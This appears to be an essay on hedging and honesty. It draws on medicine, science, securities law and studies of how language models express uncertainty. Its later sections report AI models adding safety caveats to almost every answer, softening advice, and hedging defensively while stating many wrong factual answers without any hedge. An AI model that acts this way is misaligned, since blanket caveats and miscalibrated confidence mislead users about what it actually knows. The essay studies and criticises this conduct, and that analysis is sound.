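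Benton and van Elswyk doubt that commitment theories can explain why admitting to weaker evidence should lighten a speaker's commitment. Another objection is that, in practice, the doctors who receive such reports read "cannot exclude" as information about the scan, not as a remark about the radiologist's liability, and some order another scan because of it. If the radiologist knows this, she can't excuse herself by pointing to what she privately meant.

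Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* describes a different kind of fault. A liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, because he is after some other effect, and he hides this indifference from his audience. Blanket hedging fits this description well. If a clinic ends every letter with "this assessment may be wrong", the statement is true, but nobody there has considered how likely the assessment of a particular patient's mole is to be wrong.

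The dermatologist who is 90% sure and writes "possible" fits Frankfurt's sense of bullshit less well, because she keeps careful track of what she believes so that she can express less certainty than she has. The clinic's disclaimer hides nothing if every reader recognizes it as routine, so it is bullshit in this sense only if patients are meant to take it as a comment on their own case.

The main difficulty with judging by motive is that kind people deceive too. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Their reasons included a feeling that treatment was futile and a fear, which Moore calls unsubstantiated, that patients might kill themselves. Few of these reasons were selfish. But a patient whose doctor let him believe his illness was minor was as wrong about his future as if the doctor had feared a lawsuit.

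A selfish motive can also lead to an honest report. A radiologist concerned mainly with avoiding lawsuits might conclude that a clear report is her best protection, and write exactly what she believes. Motive affects how much we should blame someone for deceiving a listener, and it can be evidence that she did, but whether she deceived him depends on whether she knew her words would convey less certainty than she had.

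### A high bar for speaking

Some people openly say less than they believe, and nobody objects. Jurors who think a defendant probably committed a crime should still acquit him if they have a reasonable doubt. The public knows this standard, so it does not take "not guilty" to mean the jurors are sure he is innocent.

Scientists also wait for a certain strength of evidence before they assert something. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that ethical values must help determine how strong the evidence should be. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he wanted stronger evidence for the claim that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.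 Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

The threshold formula for blame can also be applied to harm. If wrongly passing the drug would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the scientist should pass it only if she is more than 99% sure that it is safe. If wrongly passing the buckles would be 9 times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, 90% is enough. A scientist who is 95% sure in both cases will call the buckles sound and refuse to call the drug safe. She is not being dishonest in either case, as long as people know that she holds drugs to a stricter standard.

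Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the value judgments to whoever has to act. A single hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold suits them all. For example, a beekeeper might want to move his hives if there is a 20% chance that a new pesticide kills bees, while a farmer might give up the pesticide only at 80%. A scientist who says nothing until she is 95% sure fails both, but if she tells them the chance is 60%, each can decide for himself.

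Jeffrey's advice would remove most of the opportunities for defensive hedging, but not every judgment. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% must accept that 60% is the right figure, and so must decide when she has enough evidence for it. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She thinks they cannot avoid value judgments in practice. An adviser who has to use the IPCC's vocabulary, and whose estimate is hovering around 90%, must choose between "likely" and "very likely", and she can reasonably consider which mistake would do more harm. The argument still has critics, and a recent preprint, *Inductive Risk*, examines both the premise that science's own standards can't settle how much evidence is enough and the premise that social values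 may do so.

Honesty depends less on who sets the standard of evidence than on whether listeners know what it is. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, the philosopher Stephen John says that Rudner's argument does not apply when scientists address the public at large. He thinks they should instead hold to one demanding standard, so that people with very different stakes can all rely on what they say. His example is research on neonicotinoid pesticides.

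John goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*. He denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. They must instead avoid "wishful speaking", which roughly means claiming something the evidence doesn't establish because it would be useful if people believed it. Jonathan Shanklin alleged that IPCC authors' best guesses were more pessimistic than the published ones. On John's view, this would not be wrong as long as the evidence supported the published ones.

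This makes some sense. A scientific assessment is supposed to report what the evidence establishes, not hunches, and readers who know that are not deceived. But John's standard excuses less hedging than it may seem to. A scientist who describes strong evidence as weak to keep herself out of trouble is also engaged in wishful speaking, because she is making a claim for the sake of its effects that the evidence does not support.

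Other philosophers place the limits elsewhere. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position, which Kelsall takes to permit lies and secrecy to sustain public trust. Lepoutre is closer to John and argues that experts may sometimes communicate falsehoods that improve the public's understanding of an urgent scientific matter. He distinguishes misrepresentations that the speaker acknowledges, for instance by adding "this is a gross simplification", from those she conceals. He thinks the acknowledged ones are not dishonest, so the hard task is to defend the concealed ones.

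One of Lepoutre's examples is an expert panel that masks its disagreements. Suppose that most members expect about the same rise in sea level, and one who expects far more agrees to keep quiet so that the panel can present a single figure. Lepoutre thinks this can help a public that tends to mistake any disagreement for bad science. But it also means that a coastal planner never hears about the high estimate. In 2021 the IPCC chose to publish a worst case for sea level rise even though it considered that outcome unlikely.

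Even if Lepoutre is right to defend falsehoods that improve the audience's understanding, his argument doesn't justify defensive hedges, which reduce that understanding. He himself has qualms about Anthony Fauci, the American official who played down the value of face masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, partly to prevent a shortage among health workers.

Caution is honest when the public knows the standard of evidence behind it, but people often assume the public knows that standard when it doesn't. Many journalists, for example, misread the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range despite the caveat that it excluded some ice loss.

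### Can "may" be false?

Someone accused of understatement can always reply that her words were true. Almost anything may happen, so it seems that a sentence with "may" cannot be false. American courts have had to consider this defense because companies must warn investors about risks and tend to use words like "may" to do it. Federal rules forbid a company to misstate an important fact or to leave out a fact that investors would need in order not to be misled by what it did say.

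In March 2018 Google discovered a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers for three years. According to shareholders who later sued, the company's legal and policy staff warned executives in a memo that disclosing the problem would draw immediate interest from regulators and almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, would have to testify before Congress. In April and July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed quarterly reports that referred investors to its earlier list of risks that "could" harm the business and said there had been "no material changes" to it. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's share price fell on each of the next three days.

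Judge Ikuta's opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the shareholders' claim about the two quarterly reports to go ahead (*In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2021). She reasoned that a warning about what "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows that it has already happened. Alphabet replied that it had fixed the bug before it filed the reports. Ikuta answered that the fix did not undo three years of exposure for a business that depended on its users' trust.

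The judge was deciding only whether the accusations, if true, would amount to fraud, so her opinion does not establish that Alphabet deceived anyone. She did conclude that a sentence with "may" in it can mislead.

Ikuta discusses two other cases that help show when a statement becomes misleading. In one, a company told investors about its large backlog of orders but did not disclose that much of this work was "substantially delayed and at serious risk of being cancelled altogether". The court held that this was misleading, although the orders had not yet fallen through. In the other, Tesla warned investors about production challenges and acknowledged that it had already faced such challenges, so the court rejected the claim that the warning was misleading.

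Facebook's case was similar. According to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors About the Risks* (2019), the company discovered in 2015 that a researcher had passed its users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. For more than two years after that, Facebook kept telling investors that such data "may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed". The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, charged the company with presenting a known event as a hypothetical risk. Facebook paid $100 million without admitting or denying the charge.

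Facebook's shareholders also sued. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), a divided Ninth Circuit followed the Alphabet decision and let part of their claim proceed. The Supreme Court agreed to review the ruling, and Coyne's *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank* (2025) describes the simpler examples the lawyers then gave the justices. The shareholders' lawyer imagined a student who tells his parents that he "may fail an exam" when he has already failed it. Facebook's lawyer imagined someone who says that a road may flood if it rains, which misleads nobody even if it rained yesterday.

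Both lawyers were right about their own example. The student's parents assume that he would tell them if he had his result, so "may" implies that he doesn't have it yet. Nobody who hears a remark about the road assumes anything about yesterday's weather. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update*, Justice Thomas wondered why a reasonable person wouldn't take Facebook's warning to imply that nothing of the kind had happened before. Justice Barrett thought the line between the two kinds of statement was "not easily susceptible to a categorical rule". Two weeks after the hearing, the court dismissed the case without deciding it.

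Judges disagree about how much a risk warning implies. Ikuta declined to follow the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, which had held that a statement about future harms would not generally mislead a reasonable investor about the present. In the Facebook case, Judge Bumatay dissented because the shareholders had not alleged that the company knew the misuse had already harmed its business. The trial judge had dismissed the claim partly on the ground that investors already knew about Cambridge Analytica from newspaper reports in 2015. The appeals court replied that the full extent of the affair was not yet public. The two courts disagreed about what investors knew, and what a patient knows would matter just as much in judging a doctor's hedge.

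These cases are easier to judge than the dermatologist's, because both companies allegedly knew that the event had happened, while she is only 90% sure. Securities law also requires more than a misleading statement, including proof of intent or recklessness. But the courts reason, much as Grice did, that a weak statement can mislead by implying that the speaker has nothing stronger to say.

The tobacco industry used doubt on a much larger scale. In 1954 American cigarette companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, a newspaper advertisement declaring there was "no proof" that smoking caused lung cancer. For decades afterwards they called the question open and asked for more research. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the companies had conspired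 to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking, which they had understood for many years. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

Unlike the rulings on Alphabet and Facebook, this was a finding of fact after a full trial. It rested on the companies' flat denials that smoking was harmful as well as on their hedges, but it still shows how people can abuse a high standard of proof. A scientist who honestly held to a very strict standard might also have said "no proof" in 1954. The companies knew the evidence was strong and used the phrase to persuade smokers that it was weak.

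### When silence deceives

A cautious expert may object that leaving something out is not deceit. American securities law partly supports her. As Coyne explains, companies have no general duty to tell investors everything important. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing on a subject, is not enough for a fraud claim under the rule the shareholders in that case relied on. An omission can support a claim under that rule when it makes something else the company said misleading.

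Most hedges mislead rather than merely withhold information. A dermatologist who writes that melanoma is "possible" has given the patient an answer about how likely it is, so she has to make sure that answer doesn't mislead him.

Complete silence is harder to judge, because its meaning depends on who is silent. A stranger at a swimming pool who notices an ugly mole on a man's back and says nothing has not deceived him. But if his dermatologist examines the mole and says nothing, he will conclude that it is harmless, because it is her job to tell him if it isn't. The river forecaster has a similar duty, so when she is 70% sure of a flood and stays silent to avoid blame for a false alarm, the town concludes that the river is safe.

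Silence can deceive when listeners have good reason to expect the speaker would have spoken up. What they may expect depends on her role. A doctor should volunteer her opinion of the illness she is treating, unless the patient has said he doesn't want to hear it. An intelligence analyst should volunteer how likely an attack is, even if the minister would rather not know, but she need not say what she would do about it. Scientists who write an assessment should volunteer that they have left something out and which way this is likely to shift the result. For companies, a similar duty is written into a separate American rule, which requires them to describe their main risks in their annual reports.

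Experts sometimes have good reason to withhold what they know, as when an analyst must protect a source. They can do so honestly by saying they are withholding it. A minister who hears "I can't discuss that" knows to ask someone with more authority, but "it's possible" may leave him thinking he has his answer.

### Four questions to ask of a hedge

These arguments suggest four questions about a cautious statement. Does the speaker believe more than she says? Does the listener know the convention she is following? Whom does the hedge protect? Can the listener work out from the statement what she believes? The table applies these questions to the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range, the underconfident Canadian intelligence forecasts, and the British sonographer who told interviewers that without the legal risk "I would be more decisive".

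| Question | Sea-level range | Canadian forecasts | Sonographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes more than they say? | In part | Unknown | Yes, by their own account |
| Listener knows the convention? | Specialists did, many reporters did not | Only in part | Probably not |
| Whom does it protect? | The authors' standards, perhaps their reputations | Readers, analysts or both | The sonographer |
| Can the listener decode it? | The direction, but not the amount | Yes, with a record of past forecasts | No |

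The Canadian analysts are the least open to a charge of dishonesty, which would need evidence that they knew better. Nobody recorded what they privately believed, and they may simply have underestimated their own accuracy. But a manager who has seen the record, and knows that events her office calls "probable" happen about 90% of the time, can no longer treat the understatement as an honest error. If she neither corrects the forecasts nor tells the ministers who read them, she is knowingly letting those ministers underestimate what her office knows.

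The IPCC did not lie either, since it disclosed that ice was missing from its total and had no trusted figure to hide. But it fell slightly short of candor, because planners were relying on it to make plain that the total was probably too low, and calling the total a lower bound would have done that better than a caveat did.

The sonographer did worst, because this hedge lacks most of what makes a hedge excusable. The doubt is partly feigned, the patient doesn't know that fear of a lawsuit affected the wording, and the hedge protects the sonographer who wrote it. The doctor who reads the report can't tell how much of the doubt is real either, because another sonographer might use the same words about an image that really was unclear.

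## Where AI models hedge too much and too little

Researchers can test whether a language model hedges appropriately by asking it the same question ten times, comparing its wording with the probabilities it computes internally, and checking thousands of its answers. The results differ by task. Models that forecast world events sometimes give probabilities too close to 50%. When models get factual questions wrong, they usually state the wrong answer without hedging.

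### Forecasts that stay too close to 50%

Much of the case that AI models hedge too much comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten runs of a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, search the news separately, and each gives a probability for the same event. A supervising model looks for disagreements among the runs and searches for facts that might settle them. A formula then pushes the combined probability away from 50%.

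This is the recalibration formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to Canadian intelligence forecasts, but with *a* set at √3 (about 1.73) instead of 2.2. It turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, it improved the average Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The complete system also scored 0.1076, so the supervising model may account for a little of the improvement. Forecasts between 60% and 80% improved most, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

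Alur and colleagues conclude that language models "hedge too much and are too cautious", and often give about 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. In one of their examples, o3 estimated the chance that the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. It calculated that a record that had stood for 14 years had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then listed some small risks and wrote, "we shave the probability from 98% to 97%". Some caution was reasonable, because the month included the Paris Olympics. In their other example, o3 hardly hedged. It gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, when the index had risen in about 61% of past months.

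The improved score doesn't prove that o3 hedges, because an average of several forecasts tends to be too close to 50% even if the individual forecasts are not. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and eight runs of the model put it at 95%, while two that missed an important article put it at 40%. The average is 84%, which is too close to 50%, even though eight of the ten forecasts were too high.

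Combined human forecasts also need this correction. When Alur and colleagues applied the formula to the superforecasters' median forecasts, the best value of *a* was 1.72. For their own system it was 2.27, which means a stronger correction. This is modest evidence that the system hedges more than expert forecasters, but most of the correction would be needed even if it hedged no more than they do.

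### Models and betting markets

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 80 cents, the price implies an 80% chance of the event. The researchers showed each model recent news and the current prices, then asked for its own probabilities.

For events that did happen, most models usually gave a lower probability than the market. Meta's Llama 4 Scout hedged the most, and rarely came close to certainty even when the market was nearly certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave slightly higher probabilities than the market when the price implied a 50% to 60% chance, but it too avoided extreme probabilities.

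A comparison limited to events that happened can't show that this pattern is conservatism, as Yang and colleagues call it. A model that always gave probabilities five points below the market's would look cautious about those events, but it would also give 5% to an event the market put at 10%, which is a bolder forecast than the market's. We would also need to look at events that didn't happen to distinguish a reluctance to be certain from a general tendency to give low numbers.

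A model can also be more cautious than the market without being underconfident, because the market's probabilities may be too extreme. On the full set of 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports, all five models the researchers highlight were better calibrated than the market. Their average gap between stated probability and observed frequency ranged from 4.1 to 6.7 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the market. The best calibrated of all 23 models tested was o3, which Alur and colleagues found too cautious. Its forecasts below 10% or above 90% were almost always right.

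### The same correction with the opposite result

The correction failed in a later study that Alur helped to lead. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula, again with *a* at √3, to forecasts that GPT-5.1 had made using web searches. After the correction, the forecasts on 1,587 questions dated from May to July 2026 were less accurate, and their Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The difference is small, and the researchers don't report whether it could be due to chance. But they had warned GPT-5.1 in its instructions that the scoring would penalize overconfidence, which ought to have encouraged hedging, and moving its forecasts closer to 0% or 100% still didn't help.

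The two results may be compatible. Judging by the starting score, Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts, whereas Alur and colleagues corrected averages of ten. Random error tends to make single forecasts look overconfident, while averages are often too close to 50%. Yuan and colleagues improved the score to 0.1417 by averaging ten forecasts per question, but they don't report how correcting those averages would have changed it. The studies also used different models and questions, so averaging may not fully explain the difference in results.

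Someone who asks a chatbot how likely an event is gets one answer, not an average of ten, so the later result is closer to the ordinary user's situation. That result gives the user no reason to treat 70% as 80%.

Yuan and colleagues also found that when they asked GPT-5.1 separately about an event and its opposite, the two probabilities often didn't add up to 100%. The model was also less accurate when asked whether something would *not* happen, with a Brier score of 0.176 instead of 0.152. If the wording of a question changes the forecast this much, the model may not have a single credence to understate.

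Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, fitted a correction to the data instead of fixing *a* in advance. He applied it to combined forecasts from five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall improvement. He also tried pulling forecasts towards 50% when the runs disagreed, but not pulling them at all worked best.

Forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, another betting market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a statistical database. Moving every forecast further from 50% would therefore have improved the DBnomics forecasts but made the Polymarket ones worse. However, Murphy's main system used a simple statistical tool to answer the DBnomics questions, so the language model may not have caused the underconfidence there.

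Murphy's software could also make a model seem to hedge in two other ways. It changed any forecast above 98% to 98% and any below 2% to 2%. In some early experiments, it also recorded 50% whenever a run failed to produce a forecast. One model, Kimi K2.5, submitted forecasts in only 6.2% of its runs on market questions in one version of the system. Murphy left those results out of his comparison, but anyone who looked only at the numbers would have thought the model was hedging heavily.

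### Factual questions: mistakes without a hedge

The problem is nearly the opposite on factual questions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested 142 such questions on five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question in full and then with an essential detail removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters judged whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might", rather than the models being asked how sure they were.

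Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. The figure ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. From the published percentages, one can work out roughly how many answers were of each kind:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40% |

Readers have good reason to trust an answer less when it contains a hedge. But only about one answer in six contained one, and 40% of the rest were wrong, compared with about 44% of all answers. Plain wording was therefore only weak evidence that the model knew the answer.

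Sadi and colleagues measure how well hedging separates wrong answers from right ones with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Perfect hedging would score 1 and random hedging 0.5. The five models together scored 0.56. When the Brier score is broken into its parts, knowing whether an answer had a hedge explains only about 3% of the variance in whether it was right. The Canadian analysts' forecasts, on a very different task, explained 76% of the variance in outcomes.

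When a question lacked an essential detail, the models asked for it or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of their guesses were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their answers to the full questions. Wrong guesses were only slightly more likely to contain a hedge than other wrong answers (27.3% against 22.3%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. A model could have shown the user where the doubt lay by writing, for example, "Assuming you mean Geronimo," but only 27 of 471 answers stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

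The study probably overstates how often models sound fully certain. The raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some of the 75.3% contained a mild hedge. The raters also found it hard to classify the wording, agreeing only moderately at first, then rereading the definitions and scoring it again. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and a model told to be brief may leave out hedges. The researchers also switched reasoning off or set it as low as possible, and tested none of the leading commercial models.

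The error rates also depend on the choice of questions. Some questions came from a test designed to tempt models into repeating popular falsehoods, and 14 referred to a list of possible answers that the models never saw. Excluding those 14 reduced the error rate for the full questions from 39.1% to 34.1%. Ordinary users would probably see fewer mistakes than this, but the study gives no reason to think hedges would identify those mistakes more reliably.

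### Knowing more than the words convey

A model may hedge too much or too little because its internal estimate of how likely it is to be wrong is unreliable, or because its wording doesn't reflect that estimate. Terranova and colleagues found evidence of the second problem. They gave language models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages and measured confidence in four ways. The best-calibrated measure was the probability that a model assigned internally to each possible answer, followed by how often it gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, the hedges in its wording, and last, the percentage it gave when asked for a number.

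So the models' internal probabilities were a better guide to their reliability than the confidence they expressed to the user. In a doctor, such a gap would be a fault of sincerity or communication, but in a model it may be a lack of skill, since nothing guarantees that the process that produces the words "I'm 90% sure" makes good use of the internal probabilities. The models were also better calibrated in English than in the other six languages, so users who write in French or Hindi get less reliable signals of doubt.

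In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested only the choice of words, so the models needed no knowledge of the subject. They gave nine models a set of simulated predictions for an event, with a most likely value anywhere from 5% to 95%. Each model had to pick one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and describe how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

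The models generally used the same phrase when they were given the same numbers again. But the strength of the phrase did not reliably follow the probability, and the models were considerably worse at describing how uncertain a prediction was. They did not do much better when the researchers gave them the most likely value instead of making them work it out. Most of the models were small, though the group included GPT-5.4.

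The score that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used counts how often a model used a stronger phrase for a lower probability, and it penalizes a model that leaves some of the phrases unused. It doesn't show whether the models understated or overstated their certainty. For a listener, misordering phrases and leaving some unused are both worse than consistent understatement, which can be corrected. If "likely" sometimes stands for a higher probability than "very likely", no correction can recover the order.

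### Caveats on health and safety

Models give warnings much more often than they admit doubt. Sadi and colleagues asked the same five models 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. When the questions included no information about the user, 90.8% of the answers contained a safety caveat. The figure was 99.2% when the questions began "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", even though some were about ladders or grease fires rather than medication. It was 94.4% for users who claimed to be physicians and 89.6% for those who claimed to be pharmacology researchers.

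A caveat that appears in nine answers out of ten gives the reader little information about any one of them. But some of these questions call for a safety warning, which differs from a hedge because it doesn't weaken the claim. An answer can advise opening a window and still say plainly that the mixture gives off toxic gas. The researchers recorded only whether a caveat was present, not whether it was useful or whether the rest of the answer was right.

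The same models hedged on about one in six of their answers to the factual questions, although nearly half of those answers were wrong. Their caution seems to depend more on whether a subject sounds dangerous than on whether they are likely to be wrong.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also found that the subject of a prediction alone could affect which phrases a model chose and how well they matched the numbers. Their prompts framed the predictions as being about cancer, severe drug reactions, floods, gambling, restaurants or trips to see the northern lights. They cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. An anxious patient with a serious illness may therefore be less likely to learn the odds than someone who is curious.

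### Questions about the model itself

Anthropic has acknowledged one kind of excessive hedging in its own model. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and behavior, has a passage headed "Excessive uncertainty about experiences", quoted in the blog post *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?* When asked about its experiences, the model often gave replies such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic wrote that the model's "attraction to this topic does appear excessive, and in some cases overly performative", and traced many of these replies to training material about the model's character.

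Nobody can draw a calibration curve for such answers, because there is no agreed way to find out whether a model has experiences. "I don't know" may well be the most accurate reply. The blog post contrasts Claude Opus 4.5, which said it didn't know whether it was conscious, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which said they did not believe they were. If the question is open, the more confident answers are not obviously better.

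Anthropic objects to how often the doubt appears and questions whether it is a performance. According to its post, the same style of hedging also appears in conversations about unrelated subjects. When a phrase like "I'm genuinely uncertain" becomes a blanket hedge, a user can no longer tell whether it reflects a deep puzzle or a verbal habit.

The doubt a model expresses may also be someone else's. The post quotes Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who says the company wants Claude's answers on this subject to reflect the company's genuine uncertainty. A model that has learned to answer this way is reporting Anthropic's credence, which may or may not match anything in the model. Its answer could accurately describe the state of knowledge but give the user no information about what the model can detect in itself.

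### Too many hedges or misplaced ones?

On the questions Sadi and colleagues used, five models hedged too rarely as well as in the wrong places. Of roughly 1,170 answers, 518 were wrong and about 200 were hedged. If the models had used the same number of hedges but put every one on a wrong answer, 318 wrong answers would still have had no hedge, and a third of the unhedged answers would have been wrong.

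Writing "I think" in front of every answer would not have solved the problem, because readers still couldn't have told which answers were less certain. The answers would have been easier to read without any hedges, but readers would have lost the only signal of uncertainty they had, even though it was weak.

The evidence that models hedge too much in forecasts is strongest for averages of many runs, which few users see. The best available test of single forecasts found no benefit from making them bolder. Excessive doubt is best documented in models' answers about their own experiences, and Anthropic itself has called that doubt excessive.

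In these studies, AI models' expressions of doubt poorly match their chance of being wrong. This fault is more consistent than excessive hedging, so the studies don't support a general complaint that AI models hedge too much. None of the studies tested the newest commercial models on all of these tasks, so the balance between too much and too little hedging may have changed. Users of the tested models would be unwise to ignore every hedge or to trust every answer without one.

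## Why AI assistants over-hedge and what corrects it

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a large collection of writing. They then train it to behave as an assistant, largely by rewarding some answers over others. If the rewards favor confident wording on some subjects and cautious wording on others, the model can learn both habits without learning to signal when it is likely to be wrong.

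### Ratings that favor confident wording

Much of this training relies on people who compare two answers to the same question. A separate model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly. One answer might be "The bridge opened in 1883" and the other "I think the bridge opened in 1883, but I'm not certain." A rater who has no time to check the date may prefer the plain answer because it sounds more helpful. After many such choices, the assistant will tend to leave out "I think" whether or not it knows the date. Tests can have a similar effect if they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", because the model that always guesses will score best.

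The evidence for this cause is thin. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) relays two explanations for an odd finding that models answering in English were less accurate when they sounded certain. The first is that people who rate answers prefer certainty, and the second is that models learn from online forums, where people often ask questions in confident language and hedge when they answer. Both are hypotheses, and the second does not involve ratings. To separate them, researchers could compare the same model's wording before and after training on ratings.

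### Rules that favor caution

Developers also write rules for their assistants and reward answers that follow them. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant discussing medicine, law or money should give information without definitive advice. It should also say briefly that it is not a professional, or advise the user to see one.

The document includes sample answers for a user who smells gas in the kitchen. The approved answer says the user "might consider leaving the area immediately" and ends by explaining that the assistant is not a trained professional. A person who smells strong gas should get out, so "might consider" weakens advice that nobody doubts. OpenAI rejects a blunter answer that tells the user to unplug the stove and perhaps try the valve in the basement. Those steps are dangerous however firmly they are worded.

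Rules like these show directly that a developer asks for disclaimers. They also fit Sadi and colleagues' finding that five models added caveats to about nine in ten answers about safety but rarely hedged their factual mistakes. There is less evidence that safety training makes models hedge in general. Halawi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it had done so to the models in their forecasting system, but this was only a suspicion, the models were older, and later results on forecasts are mixed.

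Developers have their own reasons for caution. If an assistant gives a confident answer about a drug and a patient is hurt, the company may face a lawsuit and bad headlines, whereas a needless disclaimer only annoys people. A company trying to avoid blame therefore has reason to require very high confidence before its assistant answers plainly. OpenAI has listed maintaining its "license to operate" among its goals for its models. This shows that the company considers its own legal and reputational risk, but not that this risk produced any particular disclaimer, since a company that cared only about protecting patients might have written the same one.

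Both pressures can affect a single conversation. For example, a user might ask when a painkiller came onto the market and whether it is safe to take with alcohol. The date looks like trivia, and raters have rewarded plain dates, so the assistant might state a year without hedging and get it wrong. It has seen the alcohol warning thousands of times, but because the subject is medical, it might write that the combination "may" be harmful and that everyone is different. The assistant then sounds less certain about the warning, which it knows well, than about the date it got wrong.

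User feedback can also lead developers to reduce hedging. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, in response to user complaints, to reduce unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The notes give no figures and don't show whether the remaining caveats better matched the model's mistakes.

### Can a model hedge defensively?

An assistant can hedge defensively even though nobody can sue it or fire it, because a hedge can protect someone other than the person who writes it. If a clinic's lawyers give a new doctor a template that ends every letter with "this assessment may be wrong", she may use it without fearing anything herself. The sentence still protects the clinic, and it doesn't reflect her own doubts.

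An assistant trained to add disclaimers is in much the same position. Defensive hedging protects the speaker, so the term fits here only if we count the company as the speaker. That seems reasonable when the company chose the rewards that shaped the answer. We don't have to decide whether the model fears anything, because the defensive motive can be the company's even though the model produces the hedge.

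A rule that requires caution can reflect real doubt rather than defensiveness. When a user reports getting dizzy on standing up, OpenAI wants the assistant to explain that a drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, mention others, and advise seeing a doctor if the dizziness is severe or frequent. It rejects the bare reply "You have orthostatic hypotension", which is the medical name for that drop. The assistant can't examine the user or measure her blood pressure, so it can't be sure of the cause.

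Researchers could test for defensive hedging more directly in models than in people, because a model can be copied. They could train two copies on the same material, penalize confident mistakes more heavily in one, and compare the wording of answers to which both copies internally assign the same probability. If the heavily penalized copy hedged more, the penalty would explain the difference.

A company can also protect itself without weakening individual answers. ChatGPT displays a general notice about checking important facts, whatever the answer contains. Users can easily recognize the notice as routine, but when "this may not be accurate" appears inside an answer, they may think it refers to that answer in particular.

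### What the developers forbid

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude describing the character and conduct it wants from the model. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than Claude has. Anthropic also considers "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people, a breach of honesty. The dermatologist who is 90% sure but writes "possible" fails this standard, even though her sentence is true.

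OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The model should be more explicit about its uncertainty when its doubt is greater and when a mistake could do more harm. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

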